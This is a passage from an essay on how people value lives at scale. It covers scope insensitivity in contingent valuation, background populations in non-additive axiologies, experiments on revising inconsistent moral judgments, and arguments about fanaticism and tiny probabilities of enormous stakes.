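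The argument then moved from whether offers rise to whether they rise enough. A committee advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had recommended sensitivity tests in 1993, and regulators needed to know what counted as passing. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, who had led the bird survey, Mathews and Train (2012) point out that the usual test checks only whether the difference between offers is statistically significant. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disputed their analysis in the same journal, in *On the adequacy of scope test results*.

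Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies that tested for sensitivity to scope. After weighting for studies that shared data, 54 percent failed. The failure rate rose from 49 percent in the years up to 2001 to 59 percent afterwards, which is evidence against the view that better technique would solve the problem. For 21 studies they could also calculate an elasticity, the percentage rise in the offer for each 1 percent rise in the amount of the good. This is the exponent b in the formula R = X × N^b. It was below 0.1 in nine studies, below 0.2 in twelve, and above 0.5 in only three. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as much of a good raises the offer by 58 percent.

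Carson's count and this one cover somewhat different sets of studies, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The newer review covers far more studies, but neither result supports the expectation that offers rise in proportion to the number. The NOAA committee also preferred asking people to say yes or no to a stated price, because this is more like shopping. In a large survey by the economist Daniel McFadden, people who named their own figure offered 57 percent more for 57 wilderness areas than for one. With yes-or-no questions, the difference was 34 percent.

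Averages can also hide individuals' insensitivity to scope. Søgaard, Lindholt and Gyrd-Hansen (2012), in *Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation Studies*, surveyed 2,004 men whom doctors had invited to screening for heart disease, and gave each man three valuation tasks. The sample as a whole responded to the size of the benefit, but more than half of the men individually did not. More detailed information was associated with higher offers and less sensitivity. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. In their main analysis, only the offers for a very large spill and a small one differed detectably. The economist Jerry Hausman, who had edited a collection of critical research that Exxon sponsored, declared contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012, according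 to the OECD.

Carson is right that, without strong assumptions, economic theory implies only that offers should rise with the quantity, not by how much. A household may sensibly pay less for a second protected lake than for the first. *Do Contingent Valuation Estimations Pass a 'Scope' Test?* makes a similar point about two proposed tests, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues found a test that avoids much of this difficulty. Apart from a small effect of having less money left, what someone would pay for A and B together should equal what they would pay for A, plus what they would pay for B if they already had A, however little they want B. Baron reports the result for areas of protected forest. People who heard that one area was already safe offered as much for a second as others had offered for the first, and the same was true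 of a third area. But the offer for all three at once was hardly higher than the offer for one. If the separate offers were $40 each, for example, the offer for all three should have been about $120, but it would have been close to $40. Wanting each additional area less therefore does not explain their answers.

### If each further life is worth less

Someone might still hold, as a moral view and not as a description of how shoppers behave, that each additional life counts for less than the last. They have to say where the count begins. If it restarts with each disaster, then rescuing the child in the river again matters less because others have been saved that day. If it begins with everyone who has ever lived, the view makes little difference.

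Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, put the number of humans who have ever lived at about 100 billion. Suppose the value of a world grows with the square root of the number of good lives in it. Adding 200,000 lives to 100 billion then raises the value by about 0.316, and adding 2,000 raises it by about 0.00316. The larger group is worth almost exactly a hundred times as much because the curve is practically straight over such small additions.

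Tarsney and Thomas prove a result of this kind for many theories about which outcomes are better. On an additive theory, a world's value is the sum of separate contributions from each life. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, is not additive. Neither are "variable value" views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling. The proof depends on the background population, meaning the people and animals whose existence and welfare our choice doesn't affect.

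For average utilitarianism the algebra is short. Let the background contain B individuals with average welfare c. Adding n people with welfare w changes the average by

n(w − c) / (B + n)

If B is far larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so the expression rises almost in proportion to n. Each new life contributes its welfare minus c, as it would on an additive theory. The table uses their example of ten billion people with welfare 1. We can change nothing, raise everyone's welfare to 2, or create new people with welfare 1.5. I set the number of new people at ten billion and the background at ten trillion individuals with average welfare 0.

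| Option | Total welfare | Average, no background | Average, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10 billion | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Raise everyone to 2 | 20 billion | 2 | 0.0020 |
| Create ten billion people at 1.5 | 25 billion | 1.25 | 0.0025 |

Average utilitarianism agrees with total utilitarianism when we include the background population. Without that population, it ranks raising everyone's welfare first, no matter how many people we could create.

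Ten trillion is a conservative figure. Counting only mammals since the dinosaurs died out, Tarsney and Thomas estimate about 660,000 trillion individuals. To address the objection that a mouse should count for less than a person, they weight each animal by its number of brain cells and its lifespan. If mice are treated as typical, the weighted total is still about 23 trillion.

Another objection is that we should ignore everyone our choices cannot affect, including the dead. They reply that making the world better is plainly a reason to act, and that it is much harder to see why improving only the part we can still affect should count as one. They also show that two people who accept the same restricted theory at different times can work against each other. In their example, the earlier decision-maker creates a person with welfare −1 instead of a person with welfare 0, just because the worse-off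 person will live later and so will still count in the average that guides the later decision-maker's choice.

The size of the background population needed for this result depends on the options being compared, and there is no general figure for variable value views. The result does not apply at all to one theory, which orders lives from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, so that in a large population the best-off count for almost nothing. With enough people in the background at welfare 100, this theory ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. That seems a reason to reject the theory rather than use it to defend the idea that each additional life matters less as the number grows.

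The reply is simpler for rescues. These theories give less weight to additional people, but saving someone extends the life of a person already in the world's total instead of adding a new one. If we ignore any children they later have, saving 200,000 people raises average welfare exactly a hundred times as much as saving 2,000 similar people, whether or not there is a background population.

### Choosing the smaller rescue

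Suppose a charity already has the money and can save either 2,000 people or 200,000 others for the same sum. This case helps show which of these readings would justify a choice and not just excuse an answer.

Most of these readings do not apply here. Fair shares and budgets limit how much someone gives, but here the sum is fixed. A donor who only wants the warm glow would get it from either option. An official who was expressing an attitude, or who could not tell whether 2,000 was a large number, now has both figures to compare. These readings may fully excuse a shopper in a mall, but none of them would justify an official in choosing the 2,000.

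Doubt about success is different because it can make the smaller rescue the right one. If the larger project has less than a hundredth of the smaller one's chance of success, the smaller one can be expected to save more people. But an official who reasons this way is still multiplying by the number of lives to make her choice.

Even if each further life counts for less than the one before, saving 200,000 lives is still worth more than saving 2,000, because the total value keeps rising. This view could favour the smaller rescue only if the larger one were riskier or cost more. To prefer saving the 2,000 for their number alone, someone would have to think that the total value falls as more lives are saved, and I know of nobody who defends that as an account of what lives are worth.

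The remaining consideration, the survival of a group, is a real reason to save the 2,000 if they are the last speakers of a language. But an official who chose them for that reason would still have to say how many additional deaths saving the language would justify, and 198,000 is a great many.

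## Do people accept the arithmetic once they see their inconsistency?

Psychologists have put thousands of people in positions like that of the official who can compare both figures. They show participants both options at once, explain a bias to them, or repeat the question, and record whether their judgments change.

The results matter because an intuition that people give up on reflection is weaker evidence than one they keep. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of people with a sound judgment would keep it after thinking it over, but only 40 percent of people who had made a slip would keep theirs. If someone gives up a judgment, the odds that it was a slip triple, because people drop 60 percent of slips and only 20 percent of sound judgments. If they keep it, the odds halve. But if people drop sound and mistaken judgments equally often, perhaps because the researcher seems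 to want a different answer, their change of mind is no evidence either way.

### Approving of the straight line and then ignoring it

Dickert and colleagues recruited 41 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Vienna. Participants imagined working for a charity with €5,000 to spend in a village of 100 people, some of whom were short of food. They saw three graphs of how spending could change as the number in need grew. Spending rose at a constant rate in one, rose more and more slowly in another, and fell in the third. Participants rated the constant rate highest. When they had to pick one plan, 31 chose the constant rate and 10 the flattening curve, going by the published test statistics, and nobody chose the falling one.

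The same people then read about two food projects and picked the one they would rather donate to. One would save 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation, and the other would save 105 of 247. Of the 36 who answered, 24 chose the project that would save 102. Only 10 people in the whole sample had preferred a plan other than linear spending, so at least 14 of the 24 had endorsed linear spending and then picked the project that would save fewer people.

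The sample is small, and the larger project saved only three more people. Dickert and colleagues think that insensitivity to such a small difference probably contributed to the result. A participant might have treated 102 and 105 as a tie, then chosen the project that left 13 people to starve over the one that left 142. A choice between saving 102 and saving 200 would have tested whether people will give up many lives to save a larger share.

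The two answers also don't clearly conflict. The linear plan gives each hungry person the same amount, which comes to €50 if all 100 villagers need help. Someone can favour that because equal rations are fair, without having a view on which of two projects to fund. Nobody asked the participants to compare their answers, so we don't know which one they would have given up.

### Telling people about the bias

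Daniel Bartels's *Proportion dominance* (2006) comes closer to testing whether people change their minds on reflection. According to Dickert and colleagues, research by Bartels and a later collaborator shows that people can prefer to help a larger share of victims even when this means helping fewer, and that making them aware of the trade-off does not seem to change their preference. If so, some people who favour the larger share have not simply overlooked the number. This counts against the idea that people will correct themselves as soon as someone points out the trade-off, though it does not make the share morally relevant.

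In *Unit Asking* (2013), Christopher Hsee and three colleagues asked donors how much they would give to help one needy person before asking how much they would give to help the whole group. The extra question raised donations to the group in both real and hypothetical fundraisers. Dickert and colleagues explain that people who have decided how much to give for one person may notice that their amount for many people is inconsistent with it, and raise it.

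People can raise their offers without multiplying in full. Someone who would give $5 for one child and raises her gift for twenty children from $10 to $16 is still far short of $100. The order of the questions may also matter, because starting with the part encourages people to multiply and starting with the whole encourages them to divide. In the Vancouver telephone survey, people who began with the whole list of services set aside far less for rescue equipment than people who began with the equipment.

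In the best-known attempt to teach people about a bias of this kind, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and Callousness*) told participants that people tend to give more to an identified victim than to victims presented only as statistics. According to Dickert and colleagues, this reduced donations to the identified victim but did not increase donations to the others. Adding background statistics to a single victim's story also reduced donations.

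These donors became more consistent by giving less, which is one of the two corrections Wei Dai described. However, the large replication by Majumder and colleagues found no advantage for a single identified victim, which weakens the experiment. If the bias is small or absent, teaching people about it may only reduce their sympathy.

### Two dilemmas on one page

Trolley cases give a sharper test, because people's answers to them often seem to conflict. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) divided 300 online participants into three groups. One group could throw a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from three workmen onto a track where it would kill one. Another could open a trap door and drop a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him and saving five. The third group read that both emergencies were happening at once, with time to throw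 only one switch.

Among people who saw a single case, 75.5 percent would divert the boxcar and 41 percent would drop the man. Among those who saw both, only 18.1 percent would divert. Much of this fall can be explained without a conversion to saving the most lives. If everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the boxcar, and would rather save five than three, then they will all drop the man in the combined case without having changed their views. The table compares the answers this assumption predicts with people's actual answers.

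| Choice in the combined case | Predicted if nobody's view changed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one person to save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert onto one person to save three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

By this estimate, seeing the cases together turned about 16 in every 100 people away from diverting. About 13 of them would now do nothing and only 4 would drop the man (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding), so the comparison mainly made people more reluctant to kill anyone. The researchers plausibly suggest that people who see both cases tend to adopt either "save the most lives" or "never kill" because those principles are much easier to state. Someone who approves of diverting but not of dropping can argue that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, but few people manage to state that principle.

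More people followed the arithmetic when they had to act. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then dropped the man and 20 diverted the boxcar. In a third experiment, people who each rated only one case gave diverting an average of 6.0 out of 10 for morality and dropping 5.0. People who compared the two directly leaned slightly towards dropping, by 0.45 on a scale that ran five points in each direction.

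These experiments compared different groups of people, so no participant changed her mind about a case she had already judged alone. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, filled this gap. In six studies with 719 participants in total, people rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged the acts separately, and as better when they judged them together. This happened even when the same people did both. Direct killing to save many also came out ahead more often in a matching task than when people simply chose between the acts or rated them. (In a matching task, people typically fill in the figure that would make two options equally good.)

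A defender of the arithmetic can argue that seeing both options, or having to work out a figure, helps people think properly about the numbers. But a matching task may also draw attention to the numbers and away from everything else. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments on the spot to suit the task. If so, there may be no settled judgment for reflection to uncover.

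Side-by-side comparison can also lead people further away from expected value. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan that would certainly save two people but add 25 percentage points to the risk that four bystanders die. The versions differed only in the bystanders' starting risk, so in each one the plan adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 expected death and saves two people. In the first study, 1,019 participants rated their support from −5 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong approval).

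| Bystanders' risk of death | Average support |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| From 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| From 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| From 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

On average, people opposed the plan only when it made the four deaths certain. The gap between versions grew when the researchers asked participants to compare them directly, so participants who saw that the increase in risk was the same cared even more about where it began. They may have a reason, since the last 25 percentage points remove any chance that the bystanders survive. Ryazanov and colleagues found no such pattern when the uncertainty was about saving people, or about winning and losing money.

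Reflection in a looser sense also has a mixed record. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which some participants thought about their reasons and others relied on their intuitions. Thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral norms, such as the rule against causing harm, in all three experiments, but more responsive to costs and benefits in only one.

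### A second chance to answer

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who developed the standard version of limited aggregation, has also studied what people do with inconsistent answers when given another try. *Fallible but improvable* (Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi, 2026) reports two exploratory studies and a main experiment with 1,313 participants.

In the main experiment, each participant judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have given both the same score. People gave them different scores in 62 percent of the pairs. Everyone then judged the cases again. Some saw them one at a time, as before, and others saw each pair on one screen. The rest also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. The table shows the second-round results for the pairs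 that people had judged inconsistently in the first round.

| Result in the second round | One at a time | Side by side | Side by side with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency gone | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Smaller but still there | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Larger | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The first column is a baseline. Even a one-point difference counted as an inconsistency, and the average gap in an inconsistent pair was only about 1.7 points. Some people who hesitate between 4 and 5 will give both cases the same number the second time, by luck or because they remember the other case. Showing the pair together raised the share of inconsistencies that people removed completely by about 14 percentage points.

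The researchers also added up each person's gaps over the five pairs to get a score between 0 and 25. That score fell by an average of 23 percent for people who saw the cases one at a time, 38 percent for those who saw them side by side, and 48 percent for those who also got the prompt. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.069). People who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some acknowledged it and did not reduce it, and others became more consistent without acknowledging a problem.

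Participants can reasonably leave an inconsistency in place. Someone who would divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man, for example, may deny that the two cases are equivalent. She may also be unsure which of her answers is wrong. Even if she makes them consistent, she may do so by changing the correct one.

People may also revise their judgments more in conversation than when they review them alone. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people representative of the UK population, in which participants spotted inconsistencies more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. Participants spent longer examining other people's answers, but this accounted for only a small part of the difference. Motivated reasoning did not seem to explain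 it, since telling people that they would have to account for their judgments had no effect.

### Choosing to obey an axiom

The case for multiplying by probabilities relies on axioms, such as the ban on circular preferences. Economists have tested whether people who break axioms of this kind want to be corrected. The most disputed axiom is due to the statistician Leonard Savage. It holds that if two gambles have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to which gamble you prefer. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices that lead many people to violate it:

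- A is $1 million for certain. B is a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- C is an 11 percent chance of $1 million. D is a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B both pay $1 million 89 percent of the time, and C and D both pay nothing 89 percent of the time. If we set those outcomes aside, both pairs offer the same choice, between 11 chances in 100 of $1 million and 10 chances in 100 of $5 million. Savage's axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to prefer C.

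In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants problems that tested the axiom, showed them arguments about it, and let them choose again. Many still violated the axiom after reading a clear case for it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022). They asked participants, with money at stake, which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms, and many revised their choices to fit.

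Differences in procedure may explain some of the gap. Slovic and Tversky's participants also saw the arguments on Allais's side, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's had chosen their rules before they saw a hard case. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested several axioms, and a person might accept most of them and still reject Savage's. Their result is good evidence that many violations, though not necessarily all, are mistakes by the person's own standards.

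Accepting the axioms would still not commit anyone to saving the most lives. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato et al., 2022) reports a study that gave people 21 versions of a dilemma about ending a war. In one, 6 million soldiers will die if the stronger country bombs no civilians, and no soldiers will die if it kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. Killing 2 million civilians would leave 3 million soldiers dead, for a total of 5 million deaths, a million more than the minimum.

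Many participants chose compromises like this one. Yet their answers to the different versions satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether a set of choices could come from one stable ranking. Roughly, someone who picks outcome X when Y is available should not later pick Y when she could have X and save additional lives. Because the participants were consistent in giving up extra soldiers' lives to spare civilians, consistency alone gives them no reason to change their answers.

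### What agreement in an experiment can prove

A participant who sees her two answers on one screen can guess that the researcher expects them to match. If people changed their judgments mainly to please the researcher, the explicit prompt in *Fallible but improvable* should have had a strong effect. It did not increase the share of inconsistencies that people removed completely, which is some evidence against this explanation. But putting the cases side by side may have been enough of a hint.

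People can also learn an answer from the experiment itself. In the two experiments of *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned new moral rules from feedback that corrected their decisions. Their preferences shifted towards the new rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices. Someone who endorses multiplication after a researcher marks it as correct may have discovered what she thinks, or may have picked up a rule. In a longitudinal experiment with 607 Americans, Pillai, Fazio and Effron found that even repeated encounters with the same report of wrongdoing can affect people's moral judgments of it.

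Nate Soares recommends multiplying, but he warns against a related mistake in *You're allowed to be inconsistent* (2016), a post on his blog Minding Our Way. He uses "false consistency" for silencing a conflicting thought just to make one's answers agree. In his example, Carol proposes five years in prison for a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family. When asked about a banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but then remembers her earlier answer and says life. Her new answer does not follow the arithmetic either, since a thousand times the money at the same rate would be 5,000 years. She might do better to ask whether five years was too harsh. Soares advises people to treat an inconsistency as a sign that something needs investigating, and to hear out the intuition they are inclined to overrule.

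The evidence is therefore more useful when people can revise either answer, hear arguments on both sides, and have something to lose. Few of these experiments meet all three conditions. Most used imaginary deaths, so participants lost nothing by agreeing with a principle about them. Hsee's fundraisers involved real money, but they tested how a question changes gifts, not whether donors would defend the larger gift afterwards.

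None of these experiments asked people to choose between saving 2,000 lives and saving 200,000 with nothing else at stake. The straight line's popularity in Vienna suggests that most people would save the 200,000, but a sample of 41 is too small to settle the question.

On whether many small harms can outweigh a large one, the evidence points the other way. *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, Luptáková's (2025) doctoral thesis, reports a study in which 389 people representative of the UK population chose between relieving very large health burdens in one group and much smaller burdens in another group with at least as many people. When the groups were equal in size, 44 percent did not always favour the worse-off group. Most of the rest rejected the principle that enough very minor burdens can outweigh a very large one. The questions stated the group sizes, so overlooking the numbers is an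 unlikely explanation. But respondents did not have to answer the argument from a series of small steps or the one from small risks, and some might have changed their minds if they had.

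## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Someone who counts every life equally still has to decide how much a small chance of saving lives is worth. Suppose an official can save 1,000 people for certain, or spend the same money on a plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18 people, about ten million times as many as have ever lived. The plan's expected value is 10^18 / 10^12, or a million lives, which is a thousand times that of the certain rescue. An official who chooses by expected value will therefore let 1,000 people die to fund a plan that will almost certainly save no one.

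Philosophers call the general view behind this choice fanaticism. On this view, for any good outcome of value v and any probability p above zero, there is some finite value V such that a chance p of V is better than v for certain. If value is linear and probabilities count in full, any V above v / p is enough, which for the official means more than 10^15 lives. On the same view, any certain loss is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger loss.

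It is often sensible to give something up for a benefit that will probably never arrive. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines Kayla, who has a minor cough and misses her mother's birthday party because of a small chance that she would give her grandfather COVID-19. The dispute is about how far such reasoning extends. Russell cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that, given how many people could one day live in the nearby universe, cutting the risk of human extinction by one part in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. (Whether work on AI risk is a gamble of this kind depends on whether its chance of success is really so small.)

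### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky thinks that probabilities should count in full, but in 2007 he described a case that troubled him. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people, a number far larger than the 3^^^3 in his dust-speck case. The threat is almost certainly empty, but paying has the higher expected value unless the chance that it is real is about 1 in 3^^^^3 or lower. Yudkowsky saw no good reason to assign so low a probability. The method he favoured for assigning probabilities penalises a hypothesis for the length of its description, and 3^^^^3 can be written in a few symbols, so the penalty is too small to offset the stakes. He still said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

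Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue in 2009. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly loss. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return with a large reward. When Pascal says the promise is too unlikely to be kept, the mugger offers a larger reward. Suppose the wallet is worth ten happy days to Pascal, and he thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is then worth a hundred happy days in expectation, so by this calculation he should hand over the wallet.

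The case is absurd partly because the victim has to make up the probability and the person who profits chooses the stakes. The official knows the odds and isn't being tricked, so doubts about where the numbers come from would not settle that choice.

### A chain of small trades

Fanaticism follows from maximising expected value when value has no upper limit, but its defenders also argue for it from weaker premises. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only a thousandth. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that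 night, holding a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years but had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Anyone who rejects this result has to refuse one of the swaps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a swap timidity and accepting the final ticket recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. They mostly leave denying transitivity to others, and Huemer's argument against circular rankings counts against it.

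Broome objected that the steps in the spectrum of pains might keep shrinking without ever reaching a hangnail. The devil's steps avoid this problem, because repeatedly reducing a probability by a thousandth of its value eventually brings it below any positive number. So a person who refuses must hold that at some point no reward, however great, would make up for losing a thousandth of the chance. Wilkinson uses the same chain in *In defence of fanaticism* and grants that some people will find this view easier to accept than fanaticism.

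Beckstead and Thomas make refusal harder with another example. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new machine would fail 1 percent of the time and then save only 999. That seems a clear improvement. Next she offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine fails, which seems better again. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if it fails, and the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. A timid person who would refuse to go straight from the first machine to the last has to object to at least one of these changes, although each adds only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one fewer person.

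Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose that no one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives, however many, is better than saving 1,000 for certain, and that multiplying all the outcomes by the same factor never changes which option is better. Then no such chance is better than curing one headache for certain either, because if one were, scaling up both options would give a gamble better than saving the 1,000 lives. There must also be some probability at which the slightest increase takes a gamble from never being better than a headache cure to being better than any sure rescue, provided the prize is big enough. An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this only by saying that the ranking depends on how much is at stake.

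### Lives that the choice does not affect

Another argument relies on people whom the choice cannot affect. Suppose someone can either save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 28 percent chance of saving four. Whichever she chooses, between zero and three people will survive in a distant galaxy. This table, which adapts a construction of Russell's, shows the probabilities.

| | 28% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance |
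|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant survivors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Certain rescue plus distant survivors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble plus distant survivors | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gamble gives a 28 percent chance of four survivors in total, against 24 percent for the certain rescue. It gives a 52 percent chance of at least three, against 48, and a 76 percent chance of at least two, against 72. Both options guarantee at least one. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the certain rescue, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Even people who dislike risk can agree that a dominating option is better, so the gamble is better once we count the distant survivors. But the choice does not affect those survivors, so it seems that the gamble must also be better when we leave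 them out.

The same construction works for a one-in-a-trillion chance, with about a trillion columns and a prize of a trillion lives. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to say that the better choice can depend on lives in places she cannot influence. Beckstead and Thomas, who devised an earlier version of the argument, count this as one of the drawbacks of timidity.

Wilkinson's version replaces the distant galaxy with the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. If our uncertainty about how well life went there has the right shape, a long shot plus that unknown past can dominate a safe option plus the same past. An opponent of fanaticism who thinks settled facts about the past are irrelevant would then have to prefer the long shot now, even though she knows that, whatever historians discovered about the valley, she would no longer prefer it.

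Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism or with stochastic dominance. He uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as this lottery, W, but save one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. If distant lives never matter, then playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

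Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin toss. If it lands heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right odds, but together they always save exactly twice as many people as W, which is what two copies of W save. So two copies of W would have to be both better than X and Y together and exactly as good. Wilkinson's principle faces a similar problem, because fanaticism allows gambles that are better than every one of their own possible prizes. The owner of such a gamble would trade any prize it produced for a fresh gamble of the same kind.

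Restricting the principle about distant lives to lotteries with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction, and the table needs only four outcomes. Russell asks what could justify the restricted principle without also justifying the general one. A defender can point to arithmetic, where reordering a finite sum never changes the total but reordering an infinite sum sometimes does. This shows that a finite rule can be sound without its infinite extension, but not that this one is. Wilkinson has since defended his premises against Russell's objections. Russell claims only that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them, not that fanaticism is false.

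### Ways to refuse the gamble

Opponents of fanaticism have proposed several rules that favour the certain rescue. The table shows how the official's two options score under three of these rules and under expected value. The threshold, ceiling and weighting are illustrative.

| Rule | Score for a chance p of saving N people | 1,000 for certain | 10^18 at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p × N | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
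| Threshold | p × N, or 0 if p is below one in a billion | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bounded value | p × N / (N + 10 billion) | 10^-7 | 10^-12 |
| Risk weighting | p² × N | 1,000 | 10^-6 |

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a threshold, which he calls Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in 1714 that very small probabilities count as zero. Monton argues that each of us lives only once and makes too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless agents, and that their long shots will eventually succeed. But even if all eight billion people alive took an independent one-in-a-trillion gamble, the chance that any of them won would be less than 1 percent.

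The main problem with ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that the result depends on how people divide up outcomes. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and someone who listed them separately would ignore them all. The same problem arises when people divide up actions. Suppose one dose of a vaccine has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a death, and an agency ignores chances below one in a million. The agency would count each dose as worthless, even though 200 million doses would prevent about 100 deaths.

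Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further objections to ignoring unlikely possibilities. People who do this are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. They also refuse every bet on a possibility they ignore, whatever the odds. So below the threshold, the rule requires the insensitivity to numbers that the shoppers in Georgia seemed to show.

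Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting, which orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of dividing up outcomes, but it treats chances on either side of the threshold very differently. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise method of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net, lists another variant, knowledge-based discounting. It seems well suited to muggers, since most of us would say we know that a stranger has no magic powers, but it helps less with a fair lottery, where few people would claim to know that a given ticket will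 lose.

Bounded value puts a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. In the table the ceiling is 1, so a one-in-a-trillion gamble can't score above 10^-12, whatever the prize. One drawback is extreme caution when the stakes are high. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the other, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happy life.

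A ceiling can also favour an option that gives everyone a worse chance of survival. Under the table's formula, a 50 percent chance of saving all of 10 billion people scores 0.25, while saving 4 billion of them for certain, chosen at random, scores about 0.29. Yet each person has a 50 percent chance of surviving under the gamble and only 40 percent under the certain rescue. A defender may reasonably reply that avoiding extinction matters a great deal, but that does not explain why the value of lives should level off in general.

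A ceiling on value does not rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot fully rule out the theory that the past was secretly terrible. The citizens can give everyone alive a modest benefit, or give a few people a similar benefit that arrives only if the theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. A calculation with a ceiling may therefore favour helping the few, even though that benefit depends on a very unlikely theory.

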